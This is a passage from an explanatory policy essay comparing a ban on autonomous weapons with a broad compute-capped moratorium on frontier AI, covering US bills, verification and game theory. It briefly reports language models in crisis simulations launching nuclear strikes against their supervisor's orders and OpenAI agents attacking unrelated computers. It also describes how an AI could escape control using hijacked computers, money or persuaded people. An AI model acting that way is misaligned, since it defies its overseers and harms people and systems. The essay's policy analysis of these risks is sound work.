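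Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would regulate what companies release, so a developer could keep training more capable models for its own use.

The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft, goes further. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It is also the only one of the three to deal directly with the speed of development. The regulator could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, which would presumably include compute. It could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect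 let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

This is the closest any of the three comes to a broad moratorium, but it would let a regulator slow development without requiring it to. The regulator could create a moratorium by setting permitted growth at zero, though it would more likely allow some growth and spend years arguing with companies about how to measure it. The superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar, by contrast, would itself pause advanced development.

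The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Its Democratic sponsor Sara Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the bill's main weakness is that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the period between March and September 2027 when Amodei worried that agents could take over the internet.

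### Where military AI fits

Most of these plans do not treat military AI separately. The employees' statement is about automated research, regardless of who funds it. Amodei's easiest level of global agreement would ban uses such as making biological weapons. Weapons campaigners want narrow restrictions of this kind, but he presents the ban as a starting point for talks with authoritarian governments, not as a substitute for pacing. The civil-society coalition lists weapons systems among the things AI is already accelerating, and its moratorium would stop all frontier models, including those behind these systems. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills has separate rules for armed forces.

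Embedded evaluators would also see little of what militaries do with a model. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so a METR employee with an Anthropic laptop presumably cannot either. The evaluators could find out whether a new model was dangerous before a military customer got it, but they could not tell whether the customer had connected it to a weapon.

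## The two kinds of moratorium compared

A halt on military AI and a halt on all advanced AI would stop almost entirely different systems, though people often treat the first as a smaller version of the second. Four made-up examples show the difference.

### Four systems under two rules

In this section, the narrow moratorium is a ban on autonomous weapons, and the broad one is the draft treaty on superintelligence, which forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. All figures below are illustrative.

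Suppose an army trains a model that lets a small drone recognise vehicles and attack them without a pilot. The model has 10^8 parameters and learns from 10^10 tokens, which here are patches of images instead of pieces of text. The usual rule of thumb gives:

**6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP**

One H100 chip running at 40% of its capacity could train the drone's model in about four hours. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals for international agreements set their main limit between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The lowest figure, from Miotti and Wasil's draft moratorium, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is about 170 times what the drone's model needs. A limit low enough to cover that model would also apply to anyone who used a single AI chip for an afternoon. A ban on autonomous weapons would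 cover the drone, at least on paper.

Now suppose a company trains a general-purpose model to write software and answer scientists' questions, and sells it only to civilians. It has 10^12 parameters and learns from 2 × 10^13 tokens:

**6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP**

That is 120 times the draft treaty's ceiling. If the model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would still be 12 times the ceiling. A ban on weapons alone would not affect the training run, which would take about five weeks on 100,000 H100s.

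The remaining two systems are harder to classify. In one, a military headquarters uses an existing general model to compare supply routes and suggest targets, and officers approve every attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would not apply, because people still make the decisions. The draft treaty would also allow this use, because it lets people keep using existing models. The army could adapt the model with 10^22 FLOP of further training without telling inspectors, or ten times as much with their approval. If the model has 10^12 parameters, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train it on about 1.7 billion more tokens, or some 17,000 long books.

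Finally, a company trains a new general model as large as the civilian one and discovers that it is very good at breaking into computer networks. The draft treaty would have prevented this model because of its size, so a developer who got the same skill by training an old model a little further might stay within the limits. A weapons ban would not cover the new model, since nobody built it as a weapon.

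| System | Training compute | Ban on autonomous weapons | Draft treaty's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's targeting model | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed |
| New civilian frontier model | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Existing general model used for military planning | Already trained | Allowed | Allowed |
| New general model skilled at cyberattack | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Allowed | Forbidden |

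None of the four falls under both rules. A system would fall under both only if it were an autonomous weapon that relied on a new frontier-sized model, such as one that directs a swarm of drones without human approval. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has such a weapon.

The planning model may be dangerous, but neither rule covers it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025. Models that reasoned better were no safer, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were simulations, and the models are now old,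 but a general who relies on such a model for advice could start a war without any autonomous weapon or new training run.

### What happened to the proposals

The main AI proposals differ in more than their scope:

| Proposal | What it would halt | Where the line lies | How anyone would check | Who objects | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action | Disputed | No agreed method | The United States and Russia, among others | No halt; talks continue until 2028 |
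| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | A single decision | No checks | Neither government | Both presidents affirmed it |
| Anthropic's limits on Claude | Mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons | The contract's wording | Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts | The Pentagon | The Pentagon cut Anthropic off; two courts disagree about the law |
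| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Particular uses and abilities | Examples, without agreed tests | No agreed method | Readers who find the lines unclear | No enforceable agreement |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Undefined | No method given | Pentagon officials and some AI researchers | No laboratory paused |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | 10^24 FLOP, plus a list of research subjects | Chip registers and inspections | US officials who say China would not pause | No government has adopted it |
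| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and, for a time, other advanced development | A broad definition | A new federal agency | People who want an international agreement first | Unlikely to pass |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Nothing; companies would slow down | No stated speed | Evaluators inside each company | Critics who suspect self-interest | Evaluators have begun work; companies keep releasing models |
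| Civil-society moratorium, 2026 | Developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Risk of severe or widespread harm | No working method yet | The Trump administration, which resists even a slowdown | No government has imposed it |

Narrow proposals have not clearly done better than broad ones. The Biden–Xi statement is the only halt in the table that the governments concerned have accepted, and neither had to give up a weapon it wanted. States also gave up little by banning blinding lasers. CNAS, which studied attempts at arms control since ancient times, considers a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Most successful bans covered weapons that were not very effective.

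Autonomous drones do poorly by that measure because armies at war badly want them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a paper on why competitors fail to restrain themselves, cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones in the war in Ukraine fail because of jamming or out-of-range targets. A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link solves much of this problem. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, so even a modest improvement would matter a great deal. The two sides never agreed to any limit on drones, though, so the war doesn't show whether they would have kept to one.

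CNAS also found that complicated rules tend to hold up better in peacetime than in battle. In the early twentieth century, governments agreed that submarines and bombers could attack some targets but not others, and in wartime they soon broke those rules. A requirement for meaningful human control would be a similar rule, and soldiers would have to follow it while the enemy was jamming their drones. A limit on training applies much earlier, in a data centre far from the fighting. A government that expected to lose a war might break that limit too, but it would need months to benefit.

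### Starting with the armed forces

Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggest limiting compute only for military AI. They favor limiting compute because inspectors can measure it. But they accept that limiting general-purpose models is contentious because it could hold back innovation, weaken a country's economy, invade privacy or concentrate power. Limits that applied only to armed forces would let civilians keep the benefits of better AI and give the companies that make it less reason to object.

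The idea depends on a hypothesis that Fujimoto and Benz have not yet tested. They suspect that compute is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The hypothesis looks doubtful for weapons, because a drone's model can be deadly after four hours of training on one chip. It is more plausible for planning, where larger models probably give better advice.

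A lot also depends on what counts as military. Fujimoto and Benz include any system that a country's armed forces develop, operate or use. Under that definition the existing planning model would be military AI, so a compute limit could forbid an army to use it even though a civilian company trained it. This would close the gap that both other rules leave open. But the Pentagon would have to give up every large commercial model, even for routine reports, which is far more than Anthropic asked of it. If the limit applied only to models that armies train themselves, armies could keep buying commercial ones, and very little would change.

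A military limit would be no easier to check. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Nobody has an instrument that can distinguish a forbidden AI system from a permitted one in this way. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons, and they concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now". In the meantime, they see a use for confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their military AI without accepting any limit.

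The proposal would therefore reduce opposition from companies but not from armed forces, which, along with their governments, have so far blocked limits on weapons. Exempting civilian AI is still an advantage. A government that halts work on autonomous drones because it overestimated their danger loses some military strength, while a broad halt based on the same mistake about frontier AI may deprive patients of a treatment.

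### Whether military and civilian AI can be separated

Dasdan thinks a halt on military AI alone would not work, because civilian advances are also military advances. Companies and armies use the same models, training methods and chips. If governments restricted only military work, developers could call their work civilian, and inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise. A government serious about limiting military AI would eventually have to limit commercial AI as well, at a large cost to its economy.

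Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in eight respects, including how easily inspectors can observe it and whether armies have a substitute, and considers the difficulty of separating military from civilian AI the most important obstacle. The ratings are one author's judgement, but they broadly agree with Vaynman and Volpe's argument, based on a study of past treaties, about distinguishing military from civilian uses. Anthropic's Mythos is a recent example of this difficulty, because its cyber skills came with a general improvement in the model.

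This is a convincing argument against trying to halt military research, but a less convincing one against banning a weapon. Progress in language models does not by itself produce an armed drone. Somebody still has to connect the model to the weapon, test it, make thousands of copies and order soldiers to use them. A ban could apply to those steps without restricting the research.

CNAS supports this distinction with the history of submarines and military aircraft. Both relied on the internal combustion engine, which civilians also used widely, and governments tried to limit the weapons without limiting the engine. Those limits mostly failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because governments had trouble identifying a submarine. The comparison is weaker for a drone that a software update can make autonomous overnight, because a civilian vehicle could not be turned into a submarine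 that quickly.

If Dasdan is right that civilian and military AI are inseparable, that is also an argument for a broad moratorium, because stopping development of a civilian frontier model would keep it from the armies that would have bought it. Supporters of a weapons ban who worry mainly about AI in military headquarters might get more of what they want from a limit on training. Such a limit would do almost nothing for those who worry about cheap drones, because the models in those drones are too small for it to cover.

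### Danger without a weapon

The main argument for a broad moratorium is that an AI system could escape human control even if nobody had made it a weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the report containing the draft treaty, distinguishes this danger from people misusing AI. Engineered pandemics, wars and AI-run police states would be terrible, but Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive them. If an AI permanently took power from people, nobody could correct the mistake.

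Such a system could start without weapons, using hijacked computers, money or people it had persuaded to help. The OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated computers in 2026 had no weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would at most remove one of the tools a rogue system might use. A narrow moratorium therefore offers little to people who think loss of control is likely. Those who think it is fantasy will see the broad moratorium as an enormous sacrifice for very little benefit.

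Scher and colleagues hope to persuade some sceptics by pointing out that a halt would also reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and cyberattacks. Many people signed the 2023 letter for such reasons. But a coalition with mixed motives may disagree about when to end the halt. Finke notes that countries would have to agree on why they were limiting AI as well as on the limit itself. A government that joined to protect jobs might refuse to lift the halt when researchers learned to control AI, while one that joined to prevent extinction might not care about jobs.

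### Counting chips instead of judging intentions

A broad moratorium has a practical advantage because inspectors can check compliance by counting chips, without having to judge intentions. Scholefield and colleagues quote other researchers who describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, governments can deny people access to it, and both can measure it. Very few companies can make the necessary hardware, so inspectors could start at a small number of factories. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips require. A weapons-only moratorium would be harder to inspect because drone workshops are far more numerous and use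 ordinary parts.

The advantage shrinks once governments start making exceptions. Officials considering exceptions to the draft treaty's ceiling would have to decide what a proposed model was really for and whether it could do something else, the same questions that make a weapons ban hard to enforce. Governments could keep the rule simple by refusing all exceptions, but the halt would then stop more beneficial projects and have fewer supporters.

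A limit on training compute also becomes less effective as training methods improve, because a run below the limit then produces a more capable model. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have members meet at least once a year to review the limit, while other researchers suggest reviewing such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Diplomats in Geneva spent a night arguing over the word "negotiate", so either schedule would be demanding for them.

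Compute limits would also restrict a harmless civilian model as much as one of the same size that is skilled at cyberattack. They are this imprecise because inspectors need a rule they can apply in advance.

### The cost, and what rivals would gain

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful abilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A weapons ban would avoid nearly all of the economic cost, but it could harm people if supporters of autonomous weapons are right that robots could obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers.

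Both kinds of halt could fail because a rival gains by ignoring them. Dasdan uses game theory to describe the problem, with a value for each of four outcomes:

- T: a country races ahead while the others stop.
- R: everyone stops.
- P: everyone races.
- S: a country stops while the others race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, where T > R > P > S, each country does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would prefer a shared halt to a shared race. If R is greater than T instead, a country would rather stop as long as it is sure the others will. The agreement then needs good inspections to reassure everyone but depends much less on punishment. Dasdan finds the prisoner's dilemma plausible for frontier AI, but notes that other researchers' models sometimes have R greater than T.

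Autonomous drones look like a prisoner's dilemma, because an army that kept them while its enemy gave them up would have a clear advantage and little reason to fear its own drones. Superintelligence might be different. Suppose a government thinks that being the only one to have it would be worth 25% more than a shared halt, but that losing control of it would leave the government with nothing. If the chance of losing control is p, then racing alone is worth:

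**1.25 × (1 − p)**

A shared halt is worth 1, so it becomes the better choice once p is above 20%. If the government gives human extinction a negative value, as it presumably should, a smaller p is enough. These invented numbers show how a broad moratorium could be more stable than a ban on drones, but only if both Washington and Beijing believe in the danger. If either does not, T stays above R, and breaking the broad moratorium brings a larger gain than breaking the drone ban.

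American officials have so far talked as if racing were the better choice. American models are also only about seven months ahead of China's, on the estimate Finke uses. A government with such a short lead cannot wait long before responding to a suspicion that the other side is cheating, so bad intelligence could end a halt that both governments wanted.

### Combining the two, or putting one before the other

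Governments could adopt both moratoria at once, which would stop three of the four systems in the test and leave the planning model in use. But the two would need different inspectors, since a chip register does not record what software a drone runs, and an expert on drones would not notice a forbidden training run. Putting both in a single treaty would also unite their opponents, because armies would resist the moratorium on weapons and AI companies would resist the one on development.

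Separate agreements seem more promising, partly because they need different members. CNAS concludes that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree. Only a few countries can train a frontier model, so the United States and China could begin a broad moratorium between themselves. A weapons moratorium would need more members, because many countries can build armed drones. If governments took both subjects to the CCW, which works by consensus, Russia could veto a limit on frontier training runs even though it may not be able to carry out such runs itself.

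Governments could also start with a moratorium on weapons and build on it towards a broader one. CNAS finds that arms agreements often follow earlier ones on similar subjects, and thinks the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. Scher and colleagues likewise sketch a staged path that begins with promises about military use. But talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade without producing a moratorium. Even if they succeeded, they would not produce a list of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will keep spreading in the meantime and that governments may build secret data centres.

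Starting with the broad moratorium has a similar disadvantage, because it delays the one on weapons. CNAS notes that a new weapon can be easier to ban before armies depend on it, and armies are quickly coming to depend on autonomous drones. Waiting makes both moratoriums harder to achieve, so there is little reason to delay either for the other.

Some preparations would be useful before anyone agreed on what to stop. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could locate AI chips in stages, which might begin with data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and continue with those of more than 10,000 in the next 30. Counting in stages would give cheats more time to hide smaller clusters. But a register of chips does not by itself stop anyone's work, and it could include military data centres from the beginning.

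Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Models above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Requiring evidence before a halt should make the treaty easier to sign. However, Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. The AI Futures Project's Plan A also puts inspections before the pause. Both approaches work best if AI becomes dangerous gradually. If a model could escape control before the auditors understood it, a pause that depended on their findings would start too late.

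### A broad halt that exempts the armed forces

A government might exempt its military from a broad moratorium so that its generals accept it. The EU's AI Act already exempts military systems. Under such an exemption, the army in the four-system test could still use its drones and its planning model. The company could not train its civilian model or the one skilled at cyberattack, but a defence ministry could train both.

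If a general moratorium exempted military work, the public would lose the benefits of better AI while most of the military dangers remained, which is the reverse of what Fujimoto and Benz propose. The danger of losing control of AI would also remain, because it doesn't depend on who pays for the training. Progress might be slower without commercial customers, but it would probably continue in secret.

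Companies would also have an obvious way round the halt. Dasdan worries that developers would call military research civilian if only military research were restricted. If armies were exempt, developers would instead call civilian research military, and a company with a defence contract could continue much as before. Rival governments that saw large training runs move into military programmes would probably see them as a threat and start programmes of their own.

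Keeping secrets does not require an exemption this wide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections and chip tracking may be much harder if AI data centres are on military sites, because inspectors could learn other secrets there. It suggests keeping the data centres separate from military sites. The 1991 START treaty similarly forbade the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping long-range nuclear missiles at space-launch sites. Armed forces could keep foreign inspectors away from their most sensitive bases if they did all their large-scale computing somewhere else.

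The draft treaty's lighter checks for military data centres are another compromise, since the training limits would still apply there. Either compromise might satisfy generals who worry about spies, but generals who want to train a more powerful model than their enemy's would reject both.
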